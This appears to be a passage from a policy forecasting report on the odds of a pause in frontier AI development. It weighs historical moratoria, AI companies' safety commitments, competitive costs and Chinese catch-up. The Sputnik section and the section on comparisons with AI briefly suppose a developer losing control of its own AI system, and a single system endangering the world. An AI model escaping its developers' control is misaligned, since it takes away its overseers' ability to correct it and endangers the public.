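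Burr and Montford put the two countries' combined total for 1961 and 1962 at more than 200 tests, all after the moratorium broke. That was nearly as many as the three powers had held in the atmosphere in the six years to 1958. Weapons designers had kept working during the moratorium, so both countries came out of it with new designs to try. Eisenhower had said openly that research, development and laboratory experiments would continue. A pause in training AI models could end in a similar surge if research went on and companies kept adding chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on restraint between the United States and China, points out that growing computing power also makes cheating quicker, because a country that secretly resumed could pass the frozen frontier sooner.

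The way the moratorium ended also made another one harder to arrange. When India proposed a new ban without inspections, the Kennedy administration insisted on a treaty, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history. The three powers signed a treaty in 1963 that banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, and they moved their testing underground.

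The first year of this pause counts as coordinated under this report's definition. No government signed anything, but the three set a common date for talks and tied their suspensions to it. After December 1959 the United States was under no commitment, and a forecaster could reasonably classify the next twenty months as either coordinated or uncoordinated.

### A superpower that stopped alone

In July 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced a halt to Soviet nuclear tests from 6 August until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined in. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban* lists the extensions that followed. In January 1986 Gorbachev extended the halt to the end of March, and then until the next American test, which came on 10 April. The Soviet government announced the next day that the halt was over, but Gorbachev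 renewed it after the Chernobyl nuclear accident later that month, eventually until 1 January 1987.

The United States kept testing throughout the Soviet halt. A White House spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't* argued that nuclear weapons were central to deterrence, that the Soviet Union had made rapid gains, and that the United States needed tests to respond. According to the Nuclear Museum, joining the halt would also have stopped development of President Reagan's planned missile defence system.

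In mid-December 1986, the Communist Party's Central Committee secretly resolved to resume Soviet nuclear testing after the first American test of 1987. In the resolution, which the Wilson Center has translated, the committee called the halt politically valuable but counted 23 American tests since it began. (The government gave the number as 24 in a public statement a few days later (Los Angeles Times, 1986).) The United States tested in early February, and the Soviet Union followed later that month, after a halt of almost 19 months.

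Gorbachev treated nuclear testing as an assurance game, in which each side prefers to stop if the other does, but the Reagan administration saw it as a prisoner's dilemma. It preferred to keep testing even though it didn't doubt that the Soviet Union had stopped.

It is more surprising that the Soviet Union could go so long without testing. According to a document in the Reagan Library, Soviet citizens wrote to Gorbachev in alarm, and he twice went on television to reassure them. But each side already had tens of thousands of warheads, and two dozen underground tests could not change the balance between them. An AI company that leads its rivals by a few months has much less room to wait.

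Gorbachev announced another moratorium on Soviet nuclear testing in October 1991, and this time the United States followed. Congress imposed a moratorium on American testing the next year, and neither country set off another nuclear explosion for more than thirty years. Gorbachev's offer had hardly changed since 1985, but the Cold War was ending and the United States had much less to gain from new weapons.

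### Races that ended for one side or for both

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without asking the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers thought such weapons were of little use to a country with nuclear missiles, and that American research might help poorer states to acquire them. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Some Soviet officials assumed the Americans were cheating too, but the United States never resumed its weapons programme. A country can stop developing a technology permanently, whatever its rivals do, if it believes the technology is worth very little to it.

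Cost and a more pressing threat ended the naval race between Britain and Germany. From about 1900, Germany tried to build a battle fleet large enough to challenge the Royal Navy, and Britain responded by building more and better ships. The two governments failed to negotiate a limit in 1912, and Germany turned down Winston Churchill's proposal for a "naval holiday", a year in which neither side would start a new battleship. But German building slowed from 1912. Britain was outbuilding Germany, and German leaders wanted the money for their army because they were increasingly worried about Russia and France. Britain kept building, and the two countries were at war by 1914. An AI company would be acting in much the same way if it moved computing power from training to a more urgent use.

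The race to the Moon ended because the United States won it. After the first landing in July 1969, NASA cancelled the last three planned missions, and its astronauts made their final landing in December 1972. The Soviet Union's Moon rocket failed on all four of its launches, and the government closed the programme in the mid-1970s. Nobody landed on the Moon again for more than fifty years. Prestige had been a large part of the prize, and coming second would have brought little of it. Frontier AI has no such finishing line so far, since each leading model is soon overtaken.

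The space race began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Most Americans had paid little attention to Soviet advances in rockets and bombs, but many now realised that a rocket able to put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city. Within a year Congress had created NASA and voted large sums for scientific education. By 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, was three times its level before the launch.

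Sputnik harmed nobody and alarmed Americans mainly by showing what a rival could do. An AI incident that revealed a surprising Chinese capability might alarm Washington in the same way, but a company that lost control of its own system would have a reason to stop. Such incidents can also have mixed effects. Burr and Montford note that Eisenhower gave his science advisers more standing after Sputnik, and that they later argued for limiting nuclear tests.

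### What AI Impacts found

Commercial technologies have also stalled despite large incentives to pursue them. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, collects examples in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would mainly affect other people. Its researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking colleagues and searching published work, then choose a promising one and answer a standard set of questions about it, including how much value the actor gave up and why.

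Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts completed three such studies, on nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to offset global warming) and human challenge trials (deliberately infecting volunteers to test a vaccine). AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven more candidates that nobody there has investigated, including nanotechnology, fracking and genetically modified crops.

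AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering would bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that. Challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Strong social norms held people back in both cases, and were most effective when enforceable regulation backed them. Regulators also had an incentive to be cautious, because they took the blame if they approved something harmful but faced no penalty for blocking something useful.

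Scientists were especially influential while a technology was young. Climate researchers treated geoengineering as taboo until 2006, when the editor of a major journal broke the taboo. The number of papers on geoengineering then rose more than twentyfold within about two years. AI Impacts doubts that a taboo would work as well for AI, a large field in which many people have already built careers.

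AI Impacts' main doubt about its own findings is whether the people who held back had much to gain from going ahead. Replacing coal with nuclear power saves lives by making the air cleaner, but the company that builds the reactor can't charge for that benefit. Pfizer would not necessarily have earned more by releasing a vaccine two months earlier. If the decision-makers stood to gain only a small share of the trillions, their restraint is less impressive than it seems.

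The project's definition covers people who held back because of harm to others, whereas the developers in the second payoff table stop because they fear a disaster that would hit them too. The project's cases therefore provide evidence about ethics, regulation and public pressure, but very little about self-preservation.

### Nuclear power, and who did the stopping

Nuclear power is the most useful of the three cases because different countries made different choices about the same technology. France gets 70% of its electricity from nuclear plants. Italy closed all four of its plants by 1990, after voters turned against them in a referendum prompted by Chernobyl. In the United States, no law stopped new plants, but safety rules became stricter and kept changing while plants were under construction. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) reports that American reactors begun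 in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Utilities almost stopped ordering reactors, so engineers lost the chance to learn how to build them more cheaply.

In Germany, a temporary shutdown of nuclear reactors became permanent. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended the operation of the country's oldest reactors for three months. That summer her government decided to close every reactor by 2022, and the last ones shut in April 2023. According to figures AI Impacts cites, closing half of the plants raised operating costs by about $1.6 billion a year and caused an estimated 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. Some critics of an AI moratorium expect it to become permanent in the same way.

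The German government imposed this on utilities, and the same applies to Italy. These cases are therefore more informative about the chance that a country will impose a halt than about the default probability, which excludes laws made to slow AI. American nuclear regulation is better evidence about the default, if its purpose was safety and the delays were a side effect. (AI Impacts is unsure whether anti-nuclear activists intended the delays.) But those rules took well over a decade to halt construction.

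*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) points out that hardly anyone is trying to clone people or edit the genes of embryos for reproduction, although a country that did might gain an advantage and countries never explicitly coordinated to hold back. Each country reached much the same position through its own laws and medical ethics. Chinese authorities, for example, imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies. Frontier AI would be harder to stop in this way because it already has hundreds of millions of users, and few of them find it repugnant.

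### Money, accidents and rivals who carried on

The US government agreed in 1963 to pay most of the costs of developing a supersonic airliner, largely because Britain and France were building Concorde. Congress withdrew the funding in March 1971, after years of complaints about expense, noise and possible damage to the atmosphere. Boeing had not finished a prototype and could not afford to continue alone, so the project ended. Britain, France and the Soviet Union all went on to fly supersonic airliners, and all three lost money on them. The United States did better than those countries by stopping, though nobody could be sure of that in 1971.

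Genetically modified crops met public opposition in Europe. The European Union approved no new ones from October 1998 to May 2004, and in 1999 several member governments said they would block approvals until the rules were stricter. Farmers in the United States, Canada and Argentina kept planting them. Those three countries also challenged the delay at the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that it had been unjustified. By then the EU had resumed approvals, but European farmers still grow very few modified crops. Rivals can respond to a pause by pressuring whoever is pausing, as well as by overtaking them.

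A funder can stop research without banning it. In October 2014, the US government suspended new funding for gain-of-function experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread. Accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories that year had alarmed officials. The pause lasted until December 2017, when a new system for reviewing such experiments replaced it. Some projects received exemptions, and laboratories with other funding could continue. Frontier AI companies raise most of their money from private investors and customers, so no single government office could pause their work by withholding funding.

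Companies testing self-driving cars are the nearest match to AI developers, because they were private firms racing each other to sell similar products. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the company suspended testing everywhere for about nine months. Toyota briefly stopped its tests on American public roads, saying that the accident might affect its test drivers emotionally. Waymo, the leading developer, kept testing. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company then halted its driverless cars across the country. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, by which time Waymo was expanding.

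In both cases, the company that paused for a long time was the one that had caused the accident. Its main rival treated the accident as a problem with that company's cars and saw no reason to stop its own. An AI accident could easily have the same result, unless it exposed a weakness that other developers knew their own models shared.

### How the base rate changes with the cases counted

| Case | Who held back, and for how long | What rivals did |
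|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1944–45 | Nobody on the Allied side | Germany had scaled back in 1942 |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | All three leading powers, 34 months | Stopped too, until the Soviet Union resumed |
| Nuclear tests, 1985–87 | Soviet Union, almost 19 months | United States kept testing |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | United States, permanently | Soviet Union expanded its programme |
| Naval race, from 1912 | Germany slowed, until the war | Britain kept building |
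| Moon race, after 1969 | Both sides, for decades | Soviet Union gave up after losing |
| Nuclear power, from 2011 | Germany, permanently | France and others carried on |
| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | United States, for decades | Three countries flew their own |
| Modified crops, 1998–2004 | European Union, over five years | The Americas kept planting |
| Gain-of-function, 2014–17 | US government funding, 38 months | Other funders could carry on |
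| Self-driving cars, 2018 | Uber, about nine months | Waymo carried on |
| Self-driving cars, 2023 | Cruise, never fully recovered | Waymo expanded |

To turn these cases into a probability, a forecaster would start with a base rate, the share of similar past cases in which the event happened. The result depends heavily on the choice of reference class, the set of cases counted as similar.

At least one competitor held back in 11 of the 12 cases, or 92%. In only two did every leading competitor hold back for six months or more, which gives 17%. One of those is the Moon race, which ended because somebody had won. If only pauses motivated by danger count, the nuclear moratorium is the sole example, and the rate falls to 8%. If the moratorium counts as coordinated, there are none at all. (Zero out of 12 would still be unsurprising if the true chance were 10%. It would happen about 28% of the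 time.)

Separating races between states from commercial cases changes the answer again. Every leader held back in two of the six races between states, but in none of the five cases involving commercial products (reactors, airliners, crops and the two self-driving companies). A forecaster would therefore start from 33% if they think of frontier AI as a strategic contest between the United States and China, and from zero if they think of it as an industry.

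These percentages are also far too high as general estimates, because we chose the cases for their stops and near-stops. If we added fifty ordinary technology races in which nobody stopped, such as the one among smartphone makers, the nuclear moratorium would be one case in 62, or 1.6%. AI Impacts' collection has the same limitation, since its researchers went looking for restraint. It is evidence that restraint is possible and can help explain it, but it can't be used to estimate how common restraint is.

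Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that there is also an opposite bias, in which people undercount restraint because technologies that nobody built leave few traces. When a government drops a promising weapon, later writers tend to assume that it would never have worked. Maas's preliminary list has about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though many still need proper analysis. Some of his examples are doubtful. He attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but poor batteries are a simpler explanation.

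In one of Maas's examples, how common restraint appears depends on what is counted. States have undertaken or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, but only ten states are thought to have built a weapon. By that count, about 70% of them held back. Their restraint did not slow the countries in front, however. The United States and the Soviet Union kept enlarging their arsenals for decades while countries such as Sweden and Brazil were giving up their programmes.

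The leading nuclear powers paused testing for about a fifth of the time between the first Soviet test in August 1949 and the test ban treaty of August 1963. A forecast about AI needs a rate per year like this, but one pause in one 14-year rivalry is far too little data to estimate it.

### Which comparisons fit AI

Because the counts differ so much, it is more useful to ask which cases resemble frontier AI in the ways that affect a decision to stop. The most obvious of these is commercial value. A government loses no customers when it stops testing bombs, and the American supersonic airliner had little prospect of making money, whereas AI companies sell what they develop. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* notes that a developer can train and release an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later, much sooner than the owner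 of a nuclear plant. AI Impacts also expects companies to capture more of AI's value than anyone could capture from nuclear power or geoengineering. This makes the self-driving companies a better comparison than the test moratorium, and it suggests that short pauses after accidents are more likely than long pauses by every developer.

Maas reaches a similar conclusion from cases in which states and companies stopped developing a technology on their own. Often the technology would have taken many years to produce benefits, with nothing profitable to sell in the meantime, or a single institution controlled it. Sometimes the public also disliked it. He finds these features weak or missing in AI.

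The nuclear comparison is also weaker because more parties would have to stop. In 1958 three governments, two of them allies, could stop every nuclear test in the world. Frontier AI has several leading companies in the United States and others close behind in China. Unless their governments order a halt, the self-driving industry, whose leading company never stopped, is again the closer match.

Fast copying makes a long pause by one developer harder than it was for the Soviet Union in 1985. The Soviet Union took four years to match the first American bomb, even with excellent spies, while AI developers can often match a rival's model within months. But a leader that expects others to catch up soon also has less to gain from racing. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a smaller advantage for the winner makes it easier for both sides to pause.

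An AI developer's pause is also harder to verify than a halt in nuclear testing. The two superpowers could detect each other's large explosions from thousands of kilometres away, but a data centre training a new AI system may look much like one updating a search engine, according to AI Impacts. Developers could still announce a pause, as several have, but their rivals would have to rely more on trust than Eisenhower did.

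Finally, partial restraint achieves less if the danger comes from a single system. When Germany closed its reactors, it removed most of the risk of an accident on German soil, even though France kept running its own. AI Impacts warns that one sufficiently powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, much of the danger would remain for everyone if only one country or company stopped, including for those who stopped.

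## Competitive pressure: what developers promised and what stopping costs

Several of the leading companies have written voluntary safety policies that describe when they would stop development. These policies list dangerous capabilities and what the company will do before a model acquires them. A policy is better evidence of what a company would do than an interview, because staff have to work under it and outsiders can check whether the company follows it. It is still weak evidence, because the company can rewrite it at any time.

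### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. The promise remained in May 2025, when *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

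The commitment was never quite as firm as it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic insider who took significant responsibility for the later changes, points out that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had also warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was committing to stop even if no one else did, and that this was Anthropic's fault. A commenter on the post's LessWrong copy quoted an earlier description of such commitments, which said that a developer would delay "if needed", and thought it would be odd to assume an unstated exception for when nobody else was delaying.

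Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, made the exception explicit. Anthropic now commits to delay when two conditions hold together:

- It has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model.
- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one.

Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will hold back development and deployment as needed to get one, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If every competitor at that level can already make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If just one competitor adopts a better precaution, Anthropic will try hard to match it but does not have to delay.

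Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on what all developers do, so if a careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

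The argument is reasonable for a developer facing rivals who will race whatever it does, but the new promise could produce only very limited pauses. If every frontier developer adopted the same wording, nobody would have to stop in a close race, because nobody could show a significant lead. If one developer were well ahead, only that developer would have to stop, and only until a rival came near. The leading companies are usually a few months apart, so the pause would last a few months at most. The clause about careful competitors could hold the whole industry to a high standard, but only after everyone else had reached it.

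Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it might also pause in other circumstances. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no commitment applies. This leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgment at the time. Version 3.4 was the ninth version of the policy in under three years and the fifth since February.

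Anthropic has also changed its definition of "highly capable". In February, the term meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. Since July, Anthropic has considered the threshold met if its models could replace all its research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research.

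On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A document published a day earlier said that Anthropic did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

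The first condition for a mandatory delay is therefore arguably met. The second looks much harder to meet while OpenAI is so close behind or ahead.

### What the other companies wrote

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a model with Critical capabilities, its highest risk level, until it had specified strong enough safeguards. If a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

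The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework contained a looser clause. The company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It set no test for deciding whether others had done enough, and no minimum standard to fall back on if they hadn't.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments differ mainly in what each company needs evidence to do. OpenAI needs evidence to relax its promise to halt, while Anthropic needs evidence before it has to delay. Developers seldom know what rivals are doing inside their laboratories, and when they are unsure, OpenAI's promise stays in force but Anthropic may carry on. On paper, OpenAI therefore made the stronger commitment, although it alone decides whether a model is Critical and which safeguards are enough.

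In August 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders tried to hold Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to these promises. In a letter reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he quoted the companies' pledges to their chief executives and told them to pause. Meta had written in 2025 that it would "stop development" if it could not mitigate a critical risk. OpenAI had invoked its Critical threshold for its Astra model days before the letter. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI locked the model down and took extra precautions, but had no interest in an extended pause. A company that promises to halt until safeguards are ready can restart within weeks without breaking its promise, if it decides that they are ready.

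### What the leaders say they want

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that a somewhat slower pace might be better for society but would take coordination. In a separate interview, he said he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. Amodei, on stage with Hassabis, said he would also prefer more time, but that foreign adversaries were building the same technology and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he argued, the race would be between himself and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work something out.

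In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made a similar case in a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They urged the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development, and said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording.

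The petition asked for the means to slow down later, not for anyone to stop, and its supporters differ widely on how much they would want to use those means. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who also signed, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%, a figure he calls very approximate.

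Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments work with authoritarian ones as far as possible. Anthropic committed to the first step. Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, posted that Amodei was right.

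These statements are less informative than they look. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would race if its rival stopped, but it would still sign a petition asking the government to make everyone pause. Predicting what happens without coordination requires knowing whether each company would stop if it were sure that the others had. Hassabis has said that he would. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, assumes that the Americans would not. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he told Global Times, a Chinese state-owned newspaper, in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*.

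### Whether one company could stop alone

According to the argument that no company can stop alone, a company that stopped would fall behind within months. Its customers, investors and best researchers would then move to rivals, and it would lose its influence over how the technology develops. Stopping would reduce the danger very little, because the rivals would still be building.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, rejects the last step. Mowshowitz quotes him arguing that nobody should be doing capabilities research at a frontier company now, and that the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. If one company stops, Irving says, it becomes easier for the others to stop. He adds that this is true only because the danger is now so great. Mowshowitz did not yet agree, but was "a lot less confident" in his disagreement than he had been two weeks before.

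Irving could be right about the effect on rivals. A company that stops gives them evidence of how dangerous it thinks its own models are and that it is willing to bear a loss. It also leaves them with one less competitor to fear. Neither helps much if another company is ready to take its place, and the historical record on this is mostly discouraging.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts attacks the claim from another side. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks what exactly makes an agreement so difficult. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei have all called AI a huge risk, and they are rich, clever and powerful. If they decided together that they wanted a mutual pause, she doubts that they would fail to win over the other people they needed or to work out how to verify it. China's leader would have to agree as well, but she sees no sign that anyone has seriously tried to persuade him.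 (One of the four was on a world champion team at the board game Diplomacy, and she does not think they are "bringing their A game".)

Her post is a few paragraphs of pointed questions, and it omits some real obstacles. Chief executives answer to boards and investors who may replace them, and a data centre is hard to inspect without exposing trade secrets. But the post does raise doubts about the leaders' account of themselves. If an agreement would be fairly easy and they have not made one, some of them probably want it less than they say, and would be even less likely to stop without one. So a reader who accepts Grace's objection should raise the probability of a coordinated pause and perhaps lower the default probability.

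### Why an agreement can be riskier in law

American antitrust law allows a company to delay its own product for its own reasons, but it restricts agreements between competitors. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to delay new products or limit output is close to what it was meant to prevent. Violations can lead to criminal charges, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

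A safety motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the US Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies would have to show why their case was different.

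Tacit restraint is legally much safer. Courts do not treat similar behaviour by competitors as illegal without evidence of an agreement, so several companies could each slow down after watching the others. But the Federal Trade Commission has brought cases against companies whose executives publicly invited competitors to collude, and a chief executive who announced "we will stop if you stop" could attract the same complaint. Joint petitions to the government are generally protected, which helps explain why the companies' staff ask Washington to act.

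Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, proposes getting round this with Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Hammond would use it to set up a consortium that shares safety practices, pays for independent testing and enforces a procedure for coordinated delays. Without such an exemption, antitrust law gives a developer that wants a slowdown a reason to prefer acting alone, which makes coordination less likely and slightly favours single-developer pauses.

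### What a company gives up

A company that stops training new models can still sell the ones it has. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, and a pause in training would not have immediately ended that revenue. A company that pauses loses sales later, when customers switch to a competitor's better model.

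Customers can switch quickly between AI developers. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites 2025 data showing that the most used model on Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from several developers, changed nearly every month. A company that paused could therefore lose many of the programmers who use its models within weeks of a rival's release, though they would presumably return if it later released a better model. The Asia Society uses the data to argue that AI is not a winner-takes-all contest. If that is right, developers have less to gain from racing.

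Fixed costs are a bigger obstacle to a long pause. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, another of Mowshowitz's posts, Anthropic critic Nathan Calvin lists the company's commitments, which include $500 billion in deals for computing power. A company needs rising revenue to pay bills that large, and a long pause would stop that growth while the bills were still due.

Investors now have more direct influence too. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) puts its initial valuation at $1.5 trillion. Legal experts told NPR that the demands on a public company could cloud its judgment on decisions that might hurt the share price, such as delaying a risky model.

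Anthropic has some protection against this. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its social mission against shareholders' interests, and a separate trust can appoint four of its seven directors. But the seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School described how, if the trust wanted to hold a model back for a couple of months of extra tests, founders and employees could side against it and neutralise its control. They have a lot of money at stake, since Anthropic's employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares.

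A pause also sets a company back further as progress speeds up. Anthropic's policy gives an example in which AI developers normally increase their effective computing power (chips and better algorithms combined) ninefold in a year. At that rate, a company that stopped for six months would fall behind by a factor of three. If progress doubled in Anthropic's sense, the yearly gain would be 81-fold and the same pause would leave the company behind by a factor of nine. Hammond thinks that once AI can run the whole research process, improvements that recently took three to six months could arrive every 24 hours. Companies would then lose the most ground by stopping just when the danger was greatest.

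Holding back a model does less for safety when other companies give away similar ones. Most leading Chinese developers publish their best models for anyone to download. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that, across dozens of tests, these models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. A company that withheld a dangerous system could therefore expect something similar to be freely available in little more than half a year. The gap looks smaller in Stanford's AI Index, cited by Global Times, which put the difference in overall performance between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. The two figures are compatible, because a few percentage points on a test can represent months of work.

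### What Chinese developers would do

In his essay, which Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Amodei writes that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's. If American companies slowed by more than that lead, Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them. This assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their speed. In December 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk analyzed whether they would.

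Its answer is that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind, and ChinaTalk estimates that without the United States to follow they would be 13 to 14 months behind. The second figure comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, by the following steps:

1. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad.
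2. Going by how capability has grown with computing power in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months.
3. The observed lead is only about half as long. The institute estimates that Chinese companies recover some 6.5 months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

ChinaTalk thinks that following the leader is worth more than that. It prefers the term "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves effort by riding close behind another. Chinese companies can copy methods that American ones have proved, buy training data and practice tasks months later at a fraction of the price, and pick up ideas from blog posts, parties and spies. They would have less to copy if the American companies slowed down.

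The analysis considers two ways for the United States to slow AI. In one, American companies accept limits on their computing power or on the use of AI in research. They would lose a sizable part of their lead but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability takes many times more computing power than the last. In the other, they keep building but wait longer to release new models. That might leave the gap as it is or even widen it, since Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from those models.

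The institute's figures allow a rough check of the argument about limits. A sixteenfold American advantage is four doublings, so a 13-month lead works out to about 3.3 months per doubling. The table assumes that this relationship holds and that China's computing power stays the same. It treats the benefit of following as either a fixed 6.5 months or half of what the lead would otherwise be.

| American companies keep | Lead if China could not follow | Lead if following is worth 6.5 months | Lead if following halves the gap |
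|---|---|---|---|
| All their computing power | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.8 months | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 6.5 months | None | 3.3 months |

American companies could apparently give up half their computing power and stay ahead. If they kept only a quarter, whether they stayed ahead would depend entirely on how trailing developers follow the leaders, which nobody has measured well.

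ChinaTalk acknowledges several uncertainties. Evidence on distillation is scarce, and other estimates of its value vary widely. The lag of six to seven months is based on public release dates, but American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, so ChinaTalk estimates that the true lead is about two months longer. American companies have also begun to hide their models' reasoning from users. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects them to find ways round it. Following the leaders seems to work best in programming, where a model's actions stay visible and anyone can test its code. Programming is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

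If every American company froze development for six months, Chinese developers could keep learning from models already on the market and would close most of the American lead, measured by release dates. Once they caught up, they would have to advance the frontier themselves with far less computing power. They would probably slow down, but the analysis gives no reason to expect them to stop. An American halt of a year or more would therefore be more likely to slow development across the whole frontier than to pause it for long.

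Smaller Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are unprofitable and must keep releasing models to raise money, according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. An analyst quoted in the article calls stalling "an existential risk" for them. The Chinese government could still hold developers back. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls that Chinese companies delayed releases by three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI. Those rules were mostly about political content, but he thinks the same system could handle models able to carry out cyberattacks.

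### How governments add to the pressure

Washington may not think it is safe to slow down even with a large lead over China. Qian asked people there how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. The implicit answer seemed to be that more is always better. She argues that the fear of China is more psychological than technical, and that Americans mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. If she is right, better measurements of the gap will not by themselves make a pause more acceptable.

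Companies have felt this fear and also encouraged it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the influence of the race idea to a national commission that reported in 2021. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and many of its members came from the industry. Anthropic has urged policymakers to secure a "commanding lead" for democracies by 2028 through tighter chip controls and action against distillation. It regards such a lead as a way to avoid a neck-and-neck race, and Amodei says the lead would give companies room to pace their development. But Chinese leaders can infer from this advice that the Americans intend to use any slowdown to stay ahead.

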